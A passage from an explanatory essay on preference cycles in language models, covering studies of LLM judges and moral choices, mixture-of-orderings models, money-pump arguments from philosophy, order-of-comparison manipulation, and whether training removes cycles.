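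GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive in 4 to 8 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 21 to 23 percent. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models being compared were about equally good. Most of these failures involved ties and were not full cycles. When Xu and colleagues stopped treating nearly even verdicts as ties, the rates fell to between 0.2 and 2.9 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.2 and 2.0 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

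In the most closely matched set of models, GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles. In 22 of them, its verdict on at least one pair depended on which answer came first. Of the 217 instructions where the order never changed a verdict, only one had a cycle.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to hidden criteria in the judge, which could produce cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors, when answers are similar in quality. Majority voting among criteria would have this effect, but one cycle in 217 cases is very little evidence for it.

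Averaging the verdicts over all instructions and comparing 20 models by their win rates left no cycles. A cycle appeared when each instruction had a single verdict, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### A mixture of orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model's inconsistent answers come from several consistent orderings. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four tasks with 50 options each:

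- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car sacrifice? These dilemmas come from an earlier study called the Moral Machine.
- Which of two US cities has more inhabitants?
- Which of two isotopes has the longer half-life?

Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of options in every task, with four wordings of the question and both orders of each pair. Random letters labeled the options.

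Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the answers. They assumed that each option has a fixed score, that every choice adds independent noise of the same kind to both scores, and that the chooser picks the option with the higher total. Such a chooser always meets the strong condition on choice probabilities, so if it usually prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. They measured how far the answers fell short of this condition and compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets.

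In nearly all cases, the shortfall was too large for a single noisy ranking to explain. It also remained significant within every fixed combination of wording and order. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas.

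This does not rule out every kind of single ranking. He and Natenzon's models show that a chooser with one ranking can break the strong condition if some pairs are harder to compare than others. The labels may have had a similar effect. In the procedure Chawla and colleagues print, each pair of options gets two random letters, which stay the same across all wordings and both orders. If the letters are A and Q, a model that favours A would lean towards the same option every time. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for label effects but concentrated on wording and order.

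Their mixture model allows up to five orderings. For each answer, the simulated chooser draws ordering k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise tends to pick the option with the higher score in that ordering:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

Here θᵢₖ is the score of option i in ordering k. The effective number of orderings is exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five orderings have equal weights. The table gives the estimates, with an asterisk where the fit converged poorly.

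| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

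Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 had a single ordering, which favored saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The same method found three orderings in human answers to these dilemmas. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's, while the second, with 26 percent, favored saving doctors and executives instead.

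On the factual tasks, the differences between orderings reflect confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41 percent. Its main ordering placed Denver 41st out of 50.

To check whether the extra orderings were useful, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Four models had between two and five effective orderings on city populations, but the extra orderings did little to improve predictions for new pairs. Estimates near five should also be treated with caution, because the fit allows at most five orderings and recovered five less reliably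 than smaller numbers in simulated data.

Eight estimates in the table are exactly 1.00, yet in all eight cases the answers were too inconsistent to come from a single noisy ranking. On half-lives, OLMo 3 had an excess of nearly 8 points, one of the largest in the study, and the fit still produced only one ordering. Something other than a detectable mixture must have caused the inconsistency in these cases, such as pairs of unequal difficulty or a preference for certain labels.

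### Moral choices that rarely fit a mixture

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five widely used models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the morally worse act in each pair. Each act violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity.

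Wasson and colleagues used six blocks of seven descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and showed each model every pair within a block in both orders. Keeping the two orders separate gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in total. They turned off reasoning and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, so their figures contain no sampling error.

They compared each set with three standards:

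- One ranking, which the model follows with a probability of at least 50 percent on every pair. This fitted 36 of the 60 sets.
- One ranking, which the model follows with a probability of at least 90 percent on every pair. This fitted 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- Any mixture of rankings. This fitted 13 sets.

For the third standard, they listed all 5,040 rankings of seven principles and used linear programming to check whether some weighted average of them, or mixture, gave exactly the observed probabilities. In their detailed results, all 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted one ranking at the 50 percent level. Another 23 sets fitted one ranking but no mixture, and 24 fitted neither.

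A set can fit one ranking but fail the mixture test if the model is less certain about some pairs than others, as with the choices of Bob's supervisor. Llama 4 had one set that met the 90 percent standard but failed the mixture test.

The 24 choice sets that fitted neither standard each contained at least one cycle, but the detailed results list only 39 cyclic groups of three descriptions out of 2,100, or just under 2 percent. This is not far from the rate that Mazeika and colleagues found for large models. The share of choice sets with a cycle is much higher because each choice set contains 35 groups of three.

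Presentation order had a large effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons between the two orders of the same block, the model produced a different ranking or different violations. In one block, Grok ranked the violation of physical care first under the original order and second to last under the reversed order.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged the 12 sets for each model. Four of the five averages fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. None of Gemini's 12 separate sets had fitted a mixture, but its average did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any separate set. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but in their detailed results GPT-5.2 produced its averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth block.

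Averaging can add cycles as well as hide them. Llama 4's average contained 11 cyclic sets of three, while none of its separate choice sets contained more than five.

### Why the two studies conflict

Both studies reject "random utility", but they define it differently. Chawla and colleagues define it as one fixed score per option plus independent noise, and they propose a mixture of rankings as the alternative. Wasson and colleagues allow the scores to vary together in any way from one choice to the next. Each draw of the scores gives a ranking, so their general random utility model includes every mixture of rankings.

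The mixture in the first study is a special case of this general model, because each of its orderings adds noise to fixed scores and every draw of the noise gives a ranking. A coin toss is also a mixture, since it draws a ranking or its reverse with equal probability. If a data set fails the general test, Chawla and colleagues' formula cannot reproduce it exactly, however many orderings it includes.

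Their mixture's better predictions are consistent with this, because they compared it only with single orderings. Suppose a chooser always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The best single noisy ordering gives each of these preferences a probability of 50 percent, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A mixture of the three rotated rankings gives each a probability of 67 percent, which reduces the error to 0.11. The mixture predicts much better even though this chooser never draws a ranking.

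The studies also differ in several other ways:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters | Five widely used models, including GPT-5.2 |
| Options | 50 per task | 7 per set |
| Wordings | Four | One |
| Order of options | Pooled for the mixture fit | Separate |
| Measure of preference | Sampled answers, after any reasoning | Probability of the first token, without reasoning |
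| Test of the mixture | Better predictions than one ordering | Exact fit |

Pooling may explain much of the disagreement. A model could rank the options one way when they appear in one order and another way when that order is reversed. The pooled answers would then look like a random mixture of two rankings, even though the order of presentation determines which ranking applies. The formula of Chawla and colleagues has no term for wording or order, so it cannot distinguish this case from a random mixture. They found that inconsistency persists within fixed conditions, but this does not show that several rankings persist there too.

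The test by Wasson and colleagues errs in the other direction, rejecting a mixture for any departure larger than a numerical tolerance, however unimportant. Uneven certainty is enough to cause such a departure. The test also covers only moral choices made without reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence against an exact mixture in those choices, but they do not show how closely a mixture would approximate the choices.

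A fairer comparison would apply the same test to both data sets. For the open-weight models, one could take small groups of options, keep the wording, order and labels fixed, and check whether any mixture fits the answers within sampling error.

### The evaluator's vote and the model's vote

Suppose a language model contains three orderings of Dina, Ellie and Fumi, one each for depth, elegance and funniness. The table compares three ways it might use them, assuming no errors.

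| Inside the model | Dina over Ellie | Ellie over Fumi | Fumi over Dina | Sum | Majority of many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering, drawn at random, decides each answer | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2 | Cycle |
| The three orderings vote on each answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 | Cycle |
| The model adds up the original scores | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2 | Ranking |

An evaluator who reports only the majority of samples sees the same cycle in the first two rows. In the first row, however, the model takes no vote, and the cycle arises only when the evaluator counts the samples. A cycle in pooled answers therefore doesn't show that the model decides by majority among its criteria.

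Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" in which a weighted aggregate of perspectives produces each answer. Their formula draws a single ordering for each answer, as in the first row, although their description sounds like the second. They say they mean only that models behave as if they had several orderings, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

Reading the probabilities for a single prompt avoids pooling over prompts and samples, but the evaluator still has to decide that 51 percent counts as a preference. The 24 sets with cycles in the study by Wasson and colleagues are stronger evidence than a pooled cycle, because a mixture cannot reproduce any of them exactly. Voting is only one possible explanation for them, since a model whose score for an option depends on the competing option could also produce them.

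The most interesting cycle occurred in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. It involved a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. The same three descriptions formed a cycle in both orders of the second block, so position bias is an unlikely cause. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so anyone can check whether the three for this cycle add up to nearly 3, as in a vote, or only slightly more than 1.5.

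There is another reason not to take the mixture literally for a model that answers without reasoning. For a fixed prompt, the network always computes the same probabilities. Chance enters only afterwards, when the sampling step draws the answer, so the network cannot have picked an ordering at random first. A probability of 67 percent may come from blending several orderings, but it could also come from a moderate difference between two scores.

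### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate text before it answers, and sampling makes this text vary between runs. Such a model could literally settle on an ordering by chance, for example by mentioning fairness first and then judging everything by fairness. Four of the models Chawla and colleagues tested come from reasoning-oriented families, and the researchers read these models' answers after any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, with 4.89 effective orderings on the moral dilemmas, is the clearest candidate for choosing an ordering this way.

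The evidence on whether reasoning reduces cycles is mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which Tak and colleagues tested whether language models satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity. They found widespread violations, but models that used more reasoning tokens did substantially better. The result combines several axioms, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer cycles.

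By contrast, Xu and colleagues found more cycles when they asked GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before judging. The number of cycles rose from 23 to 47, even though the number of instructions for which order never changed a verdict also rose, from 217 to 301. All but one of the 47 cycles occurred on instructions for which order still changed at least one verdict. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model that reasoned only because the prompt asked it to, so this result may not apply to models trained to reason.

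A more direct test would separate the reasoning from the comparisons. The experimenter could have a model write down what matters in a choice, copy that text into three new conversations, and ask about a different pair of options in each. If the text fixes an ordering, the three answers should form a ranking, and different texts should lead to different rankings. If the model instead takes a majority vote among the same criteria each time, the answers should form the same cycle whichever text it is given.

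### What evidence from inside a model would show

Behaviour alone cannot show that a model is voting among its criteria, because a score that changes with the menu can produce any of these patterns. For open-weight models, researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a prompt.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an event's utility from a model's activations as it processed that event alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices between events almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices did. This suggests that the model represents something like one score per option, which would make cycles unlikely. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose. Probes would also have some success on a model that counts criteria,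 because options that are good on most criteria usually win.

To show that a model counts criteria, researchers would have to change its activations and observe the effect on its choices:

1. Find activations that track how good each option is on each criterion, such as depth or elegance, and confirm that changing them changes the model's choices.
2. Enlarge one option's lead on a single criterion without changing which option leads. Under majority voting the choice stays the same, while under addition a large enough change reverses it.
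3. When the criteria split two to one, reverse the order on one criterion in the majority by the smallest possible amount. Majority voting predicts that the choice switches, even if the other criteria differ greatly.
4. Use the criteria's rankings to predict which new sets of three options will produce a cycle, and then test those sets.

Finding a mixture would require different evidence. Some feature of the reasoning text or the activations would have to vary between runs and predict which ordering the model will follow in several later comparisons. Chawla and colleagues also suggest looking in reasoning texts and activations for independent support for their orderings.

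Cyclic sets are also the best test of the probes. A probe that reads each option separately gives it one fixed score, so it must mispredict at least one of the three choices in a cycle. If a cycle persists across wordings, orders and labels, the model's choices must depend on something those scores leave out.

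## Judging whether a cycle can be exploited

An outsider who knows that an agent has a preference cycle may be able to use a money pump, selling the agent a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start. According to *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the idea in 1955 and credited it to a colleague named Dalkey, and Edwards, Lindman and Phillips named it ten years later. Philosophers mostly use it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, but someone judging a particular agent needs to know whether that agent is likely to lose anything.

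### Three apartments and three fees

In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward quotes an example by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines choosing between three apartments she can afford.

| | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

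B is larger than A and has a better view. C is larger than B and has a shorter commute. A has a better view than C and a shorter commute. A tenant who goes by the majority of these criteria prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

Suppose she lives in A, and a landlord who owns all three apartments charges $20 for each move. She pays to move to B, then to C, then back to A. She now has $60 less, and the landlord can offer her the same moves again.

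The pump works only under certain conditions:

- The tenant is willing to pay for every swap she prefers.
- She judges each offer by itself and ignores the offers that will follow, which philosophers call myopic choice.
- The landlord knows her cycle and can supply every apartment in it.
- Her preferences do not change along the way.

Gustafsson defends the first condition on the general principle that anyone who prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should accept some loss, however small, to get it. An agent that counts criteria has no such margins, so we should check what happens when the fee is one of the criteria.

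### When the fee counts as a criterion

The results here and in the next subsection are calculations from the decision rules, not experimental findings.

Suppose money is the tenant's fourth criterion. When the landlord offers to swap A for B for $20, size and view favour the swap, while commute and money oppose it. If she stays where she is when the vote is tied, she refuses. The other two offers also end in a tie, so the money pump fails. Lowering the fee doesn't help the landlord, because one cent counts against the swap as much as $20 does.

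However, this protects her only if the landlord charges for every swap. Suppose he also owns apartment D, which is slightly worse than A in every respect. It has 39 m², a view of a smaller garden and a commute of six minutes. He can then make the first three swaps free and charge only for the last:

| Swap | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, free | size, view | commute |
| B to C, free | size, commute | view |
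| C to D, free | view, commute | size |
| D to A, for a fee | size, view, commute | money |

The tenant accepts all four swaps and ends up in A with less money. The last fee can be as much as she can pay, because money gets only one vote, whatever the amount. She would pay her savings for one more square metre, a view of a larger garden and a minute less travel. Counting criteria ignores how large the differences are, and that matters more here than the cycle does.

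With more criteria, the landlord can charge for every swap. If five criteria rank five options in rotation, each option beats the next by four to one. Charging a fee adds the money criterion's vote against the swap, which still passes four to two. Four criteria and four options are enough, since each swap then passes three to one without the fee and three to two with it. With only three options, it takes at least six criteria, two for each of the rotated rankings, and each swap passes four to two without the fee and four to three with it.

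The simplest pump can therefore exploit an agent whose criteria nearly all agree on each swap, but not one whose criteria favor each swap by only a narrow majority. This may be surprising, because a large majority usually looks like a good reason to accept an offer.

### Telling a pump from noise

Now suppose the tenant follows one of her three criteria, chosen at random for each offer, and the fee is too small to affect her choice. The landlord repeats any offer she refuses. Two of the three criteria favour each step around the cycle, so on average he earns a fee on two-thirds of his offers.

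He does not need the cycle to make money from her, though. He can offer her only A and B, back and forth. She accepts a move from A to B two times in three and a move from B to A one time in three. In the long run she therefore spends a third of the time in A and two-thirds in B, and the share of offers that earn a fee is

1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or about 44 percent.

The cycle raises the landlord's income by half, but the landlord would get most of that income from random choice alone. If money is a fourth criterion that she draws as often as the others, the shares fall to one half for the cycle and one third for the single pair. The pump slows but does not stop, whereas it did stop when the criteria voted.

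Even a tenant with a consistent ranking pays fees because of her mistakes. The table compares several tenants by the long-run share of offers that earn a fee, still assuming that the fee doesn't affect the choice. The tenant with a ranking puts A first, C second and B third.

| Tenant | Around the cycle | Around it in reverse | One pair, back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no errors | 100% | 0% | 0% |
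| Majority vote, 10% errors | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| One criterion at random | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| Ranking, 10% errors | 25% | 14% | 18% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Getting an agent to pay for a round trip doesn't show that it has a cycle, because it may be choosing at random. Offering the same two options back and forth helps control for this. An agent that follows majority vote without error pays at most once for a single pair, because it then keeps the option it prefers. An agent that pays repeatedly for the same two options is choosing at least partly at random.

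The tests of people and language models described so far recorded choices between options, but did not offer anyone trades around a cycle for a fee. They show at most that some agents meet one of the conditions for a pump. An experiment with real trades would have to include all three columns of the table and let the agent keep what it ends up with.

It would also have to show that the agent gains nothing of value from the swaps. A comment in the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* points out that someone who pays for small benefits that others can't see may look exactly like the victim of a pump. A person who moves from A to B to C and back to A may enjoy variety.

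### An agent that looks ahead

A tenant who knows that the landlord plans three offers can work backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, shows how this stops the standard pump:

1. At the third offer she would have C and would pay to move to A.
2. If she accepts the second offer, she will therefore end up in A, having paid $60. If she refuses, she stays in B, having paid $20. She prefers B, so she would refuse.
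3. If she accepts the first offer, she will therefore end up in B for $20. She prefers that to A, so she accepts.

She makes one swap, gets an apartment she prefers, and stops. For a long time this was the usual answer to the money pump, and Rabinowicz gave it himself before he found a way around it.

In his new pump, the landlord still makes three offers in all, but he repeats any offer the tenant refuses at the next stage. At the last stage, she will accept whatever he offers. At every earlier stage, accepting leads to one more swap in total than refusing. The extra swap moves the final result one step further around the cycle, to an apartment she prefers even after the extra fee. She therefore accepts every time and pays $60 to end up in A, even though she foresaw everything.

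This argument has a weak point. It assumes that if the tenant refused an offer that she ought to accept, she would still trust herself to choose rationally afterwards. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove the need for this assumption by asking for the money first. Gustafsson later called the design the Upfront Money Pump. For the tenant in A, it has three offers, and the landlord goes away as soon as she accepts one:

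1. She pays $20 and keeps A.
2. She moves from A to C.
3. She moves from A to B.

She would accept the third offer because she prefers B to A. At the second offer she therefore chooses between C now and B later, and she prefers C. At the first offer she chooses between paying $20 for A and ending up in C, and she prefers to pay. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she cannot rely on herself to refuse them.

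A tenant who gives money a vote escapes this version too, because the first offer ends in a tie, with A better on view and commute and C better on size and money. But the landlord could instead ask for ten square metres of A for storage. A is already smaller than C, so it loses no votes by shrinking further, and with no money at stake it still beats C by two to one. The tenant therefore accepts A with a quarter of its space gone. An agent that counts criteria is most exposed on those where the option it wants is already behind.

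The agent can lose much more to the pump if small price differences don't change its preferences. Gustafsson extends the pump to a long series of offers in which the agent ends up paying more than $1,000,000 for an option it could have kept for free. Other variations for agents with foresight appear in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014), *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001), and *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016).

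One proposed defence is self-regulation, in which the agent avoids any choice that could lead to a result it would not pick if it could see all the possible results at once. The tenant would never pick "A for $20" when A is available for free, so she refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the reasoning that leads her to pay still applies, because she still expects to accept a later offer. He also constructs a pump with chance events in which every first move leads to a forbidden result, so self-regulation gives the agent no guidance and the agent pays.

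Critics also object that money pumps prove too much, because a long enough series of offers can trap an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. In one example, an agent faces an infinite series of offers, each of which adds to its money and so looks worth taking. It may keep the money if it stops at any point, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a fee. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight cannot be required to accept them all, since it would then foresee the loss and refuse the first. He leaves open exactly where the agent should stop and only sketches an answer.

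### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different defence, resolute choice. The tenant decides at the start to refuse every offer, and sticks to that even when she is tempted to accept one. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent escapes the pump, provided it can first pick a plan from the full set of options, but he doubts that rationality requires anyone to be resolute.

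Gustafsson goes further and argues that none of the ways to be resolute rescues cyclic preferences:

- If the tenant still prefers B to A when the last offer arrives, she has to act against her own preference to keep the plan.
- If the plan changes her preferences so that she now likes A best, her cycle has gone. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".
- If the plan makes it impossible for her to accept, she had an option that was not part of the original problem, that of binding herself. A landlord can choose a situation in which binding herself costs more than his fee.
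- If she refuses because she dislikes being pumped, she is letting a loss that she can no longer avoid affect her choice.

These objections concern rationality. Gustafsson says his argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. The designer of a program can therefore accept all four objections and still give the program a rule to refuse certain trades. The designer cares about whether the rule works and what drawbacks it has.

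The tenant can stop the standard pump at B by refusing any option that she likes less than one she has already held. She moves to B but turns down C, because she likes C less than A. The same rule stops the Upfront Money Pump, because A for $20 is worse than A. A more obvious rule is to refuse only swaps that would return her to an earlier option with less money, but in the standard pump this stops her too late. She pays for B and then for C before refusing to return to A, which leaves her with $40 less and an apartment that she likes less than the one she started with.

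Such a rule requires a memory. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions whether arguments that leave out memory are good arguments about rationality. But an artificial agent may in fact have no memory. A shopping assistant that starts every conversation afresh and keeps no record of its purchases cannot notice that it has owned an option before, so a seller could exploit a preference cycle by making one offer in each conversation.

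Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, give the most general result in favour of the defence. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and also require maximal opportunism, meaning that an agent makes full use of its opportunities. Behaviour that satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions can meet both requirements. Cubitt and Sugden add two further conditions to get from maximal opportunism to choices that follow a single ranking. An agent that is invulnerable to money pumps may therefore still have a cycle, and a test that relies on trades alone can miss it.

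### Choosing the order of comparisons

Whoever controls the order in which an agent compares options can exploit a cycle without charging a fee. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe how this problem arises. An agent that keeps comparing the options in a cycle never finishes. A stopping rule, such as dropping an option as soon as it loses a comparison, guarantees a choice, but it lets whoever sets the order decide the result.

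As with the three philosophers, the option left for last wins. A letting agent can get the tenant to take C by showing her A and B first, or to take A by starting with B and C. She makes every comparison by her own rule, pays nothing extra and has no reason to complain about any single step.

He can also get her to take an apartment that is worse than another in every respect. If he shows her A, B, C and D in that order, she switches from A to B, then to C, then to D. She signs the lease for D, although A, which she saw the same afternoon, is larger, has a better view and is closer to work. Adding cost as a criterion does not protect her, because all four apartments may cost the same.

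Foresight helps only in part. If she knows the whole order, she can work backwards and keep an apartment that loses the current comparison because it will do better later. When the order is A, B, C, she sees that B would lose to C, whereas A would beat it. She prefers A to C, so she keeps A. But the letting agent can still bring about any of the three results by choosing another order:

| Order of viewing | She judges each pair as it comes | She looks ahead |
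|---|---|---|
| A and B, then C | C | A |
| B and C, then A | A | B |
| A and C, then B | B | C |

Foresight does save her from D in the order A, B, C, D, where she ends up with B.

She can also compare all the pairs before she drops anything. She can then use the uncovered set, which Tarsney suggested for choices between moral theories, to eliminate D, because A beats both D and the only apartment that D beats. If she picks from A, B and C by lot, or by a tie-breaking rule that the letting agent cannot influence, the order of viewing no longer matters. But the agent may still decide which apartments she sees, and if he shows her only B and C, she takes C.

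For many agents, sensitivity to the order of comparisons is probably a more serious weakness than vulnerability to a money pump. A money pump works only if an opponent trades with the agent several times. Anyone who prepares the list of options, such as a salesperson, a programmer or the operator of a search engine, can exploit the order in a single decision. The order can also affect the choice when nobody intends to manipulate the agent, since the options have to be compared in some order.

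### When a cycle may be reasonable

Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that the requirement of transitivity is strong but that other considerations sometimes outweigh it. They distinguish two kinds of case, which the money pump affects differently.

In one kind of cycle, the value of an option really depends on what it competes with. They discuss three runners, each of whom tends to beat one of the others. Suppose A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent and C beats A 65 percent. A bettor who wins a fixed prize for backing the winner should back A against B, B against C and C against A. These choices form a cycle, but a money pump cannot exploit it. If the bettor has backed A in a race against B, nobody can sell him a bet on C, because C is not running. He might pay to have the race changed to one between C and A, which raises his chance of winning from 55 to 65 percent. He will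 pay for no further change, because the three bets can be ranked consistently by their chance of winning and he now has the best one.

Gustafsson discusses a similar puzzle about somebody who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. Staying at home may look cowardly if the only alternative is mountaineering, but not if the only alternative is Rome. A preference between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome" seems safe from exploitation, because nobody can offer that choice. Gustafsson answers that the person really cares about cowardice. An exploiter might offer a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward, and then the money pump works again.

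Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, conclude that cycles can be justified when they come from preferring whichever risky option is more likely to turn out better. Butler and Pogrebna add that businesses use incentives that can lead to this kind of cycle when people choose between two options. The defence is strongest when the reward depends on beating the alternative. It is weaker for a meal or an apartment, where most of the value comes from the thing itself. Bar-Hillel and Margalit make the same objection to a version of the argument about pies, since most people would rather eat a delicious pie that is second best than a poor one that is the best on offer.

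Counting criteria such as size, view and commute belongs to their other kind of case, in which the agent could have valued each option separately and compares them only because this is easier. They compare the rule to rounding in arithmetic, which is reasonable if the effort it saves is worth more than the mistakes it causes. They suggest that a cycle may reverse the order only of options that are nearly equal in value. That is plausible for Tversky's employer, who ignores differences of up to three IQ points. It does not hold for majority voting in general, which can prefer an option that is slightly better on two criteria and far worse on the third.

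Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, offers a more ambitious defence. In his example, which resembles Temkin's choice of a fireplace, a man called Fred gladly pays $2 more for spaghetti than for pizza, and another $2 for saltimbocca, an Italian veal dish, but would rather have the pizza than pay $4 extra for the saltimbocca. Baumann thinks that Fred is doing nothing wrong and has several replies to the money pump:

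- A rational person would refuse to go on once he saw what was happening. If he could not have seen it, he was merely unlucky.
- The argument presupposes that people can always avoid cyclic preferences.
- Somebody who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar, but can taste thousands, is just as open to a pump, and few people call him irrational.
- At most, the pump would show that Fred is irrational in a way that he cannot help.

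The first reply fails against the Upfront Money Pump, where the victim sees everything in advance and still pays. The second and fourth may excuse a person, but they are little help to a designer who can choose an agent's decision rule. The third shows that pumps threaten more agents than one might think, so it gives little reason to worry less about them.

Rabinowicz reaches a more modest conclusion by separating the reasons for an attitude from its consequences. Suppose you expect somebody to brainwash you into doubting a claim for which you have good evidence. Your predicted doubts are no reason to be less confident now. Yet a bookmaker could use the difference between your present and future beliefs to sell you bets that together guarantee a loss. Your beliefs are reasonable even though they can be exploited. He thinks the same may be true of cyclic preferences if the agent has good grounds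 for them.

How much this matters depends on who the agent deals with. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) compares avoiding cycles for fear of money pumps to never going outside for fear of attack. It argues that most people who ask about our preferences are neutral or want to help, and that keeping all preferences transitive can require knowing every option and solving very hard computational problems. That difficulty arises with some remedies, such as searching for the ranking that overrules the fewest majority votes among many options, but not with adding up scores, which is quick once the agent has exchange rates between its criteria.

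An agent can lose money even when no one is trying to exploit it, which qualifies the first point. Dougherty imagines a kindly ice-cream seller who lets customers swap flavours for a token fee, only because he wants them to have the one they prefer. A customer with cyclic preferences still ends up with the original ice cream and less money. An agent that sorts its owner's files faces little risk of this, but one that trades repeatedly, pays a fee each time and deals with sellers who can study its past choices meets most of the conditions for a money pump, whatever the sellers intend.

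## Judging whether training removes cycles

An agent with a preference cycle can lose money through it, and sometimes takes the worse of two options. Training favours behaviour that earns more reward, so enough training may remove the cycle. Whether it does depends on what the agent encounters in training, how it learns, and where the reward comes from.

### Three options worth 3, 2 and 1

Suppose options A, B and C earn rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent starts with the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A.

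| Pair | The agent takes | Reward | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | B | 2 | 2 |
| C and A | C | 1 | 3 |

If all three pairs are equally common in training, the cyclic agent earns an average of 2 points per choice, while an agent with the ranking A, B, C earns 2.67. A learner that sometimes chooses A over C will find that A earns more points, and the cycle will disappear.

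If training contains only the first two pairs, both agents receive the maximum reward, so we cannot distinguish them by their rewards. An agent that has learned a separate habit for each pair will keep its cycle no matter how long training lasts.

Most learners do not keep their habits so separate. Suppose the agent has a score s for each option as well as a habit h for each pair, and chooses A over B with probability

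P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B + h_AB)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and 0 into 50 percent. If the scores start at 0 and the habits at 1, the agent makes each choice in the cycle 73 percent of the time. Training on the first two pairs strengthens both choices, partly by raising A's score and lowering C's. If scores and habits change at the same rate, the preference for C over A disappears once the other two preferences reach 88 percent. The agent then starts to prefer A to C, although training never included that pair.

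This indirect correction works only if the agent still has something to learn about the first two choices. If it already made them correctly 99.9 percent of the time, the scores would hardly change, and the cycle would last much longer.

### What the agent has to experience

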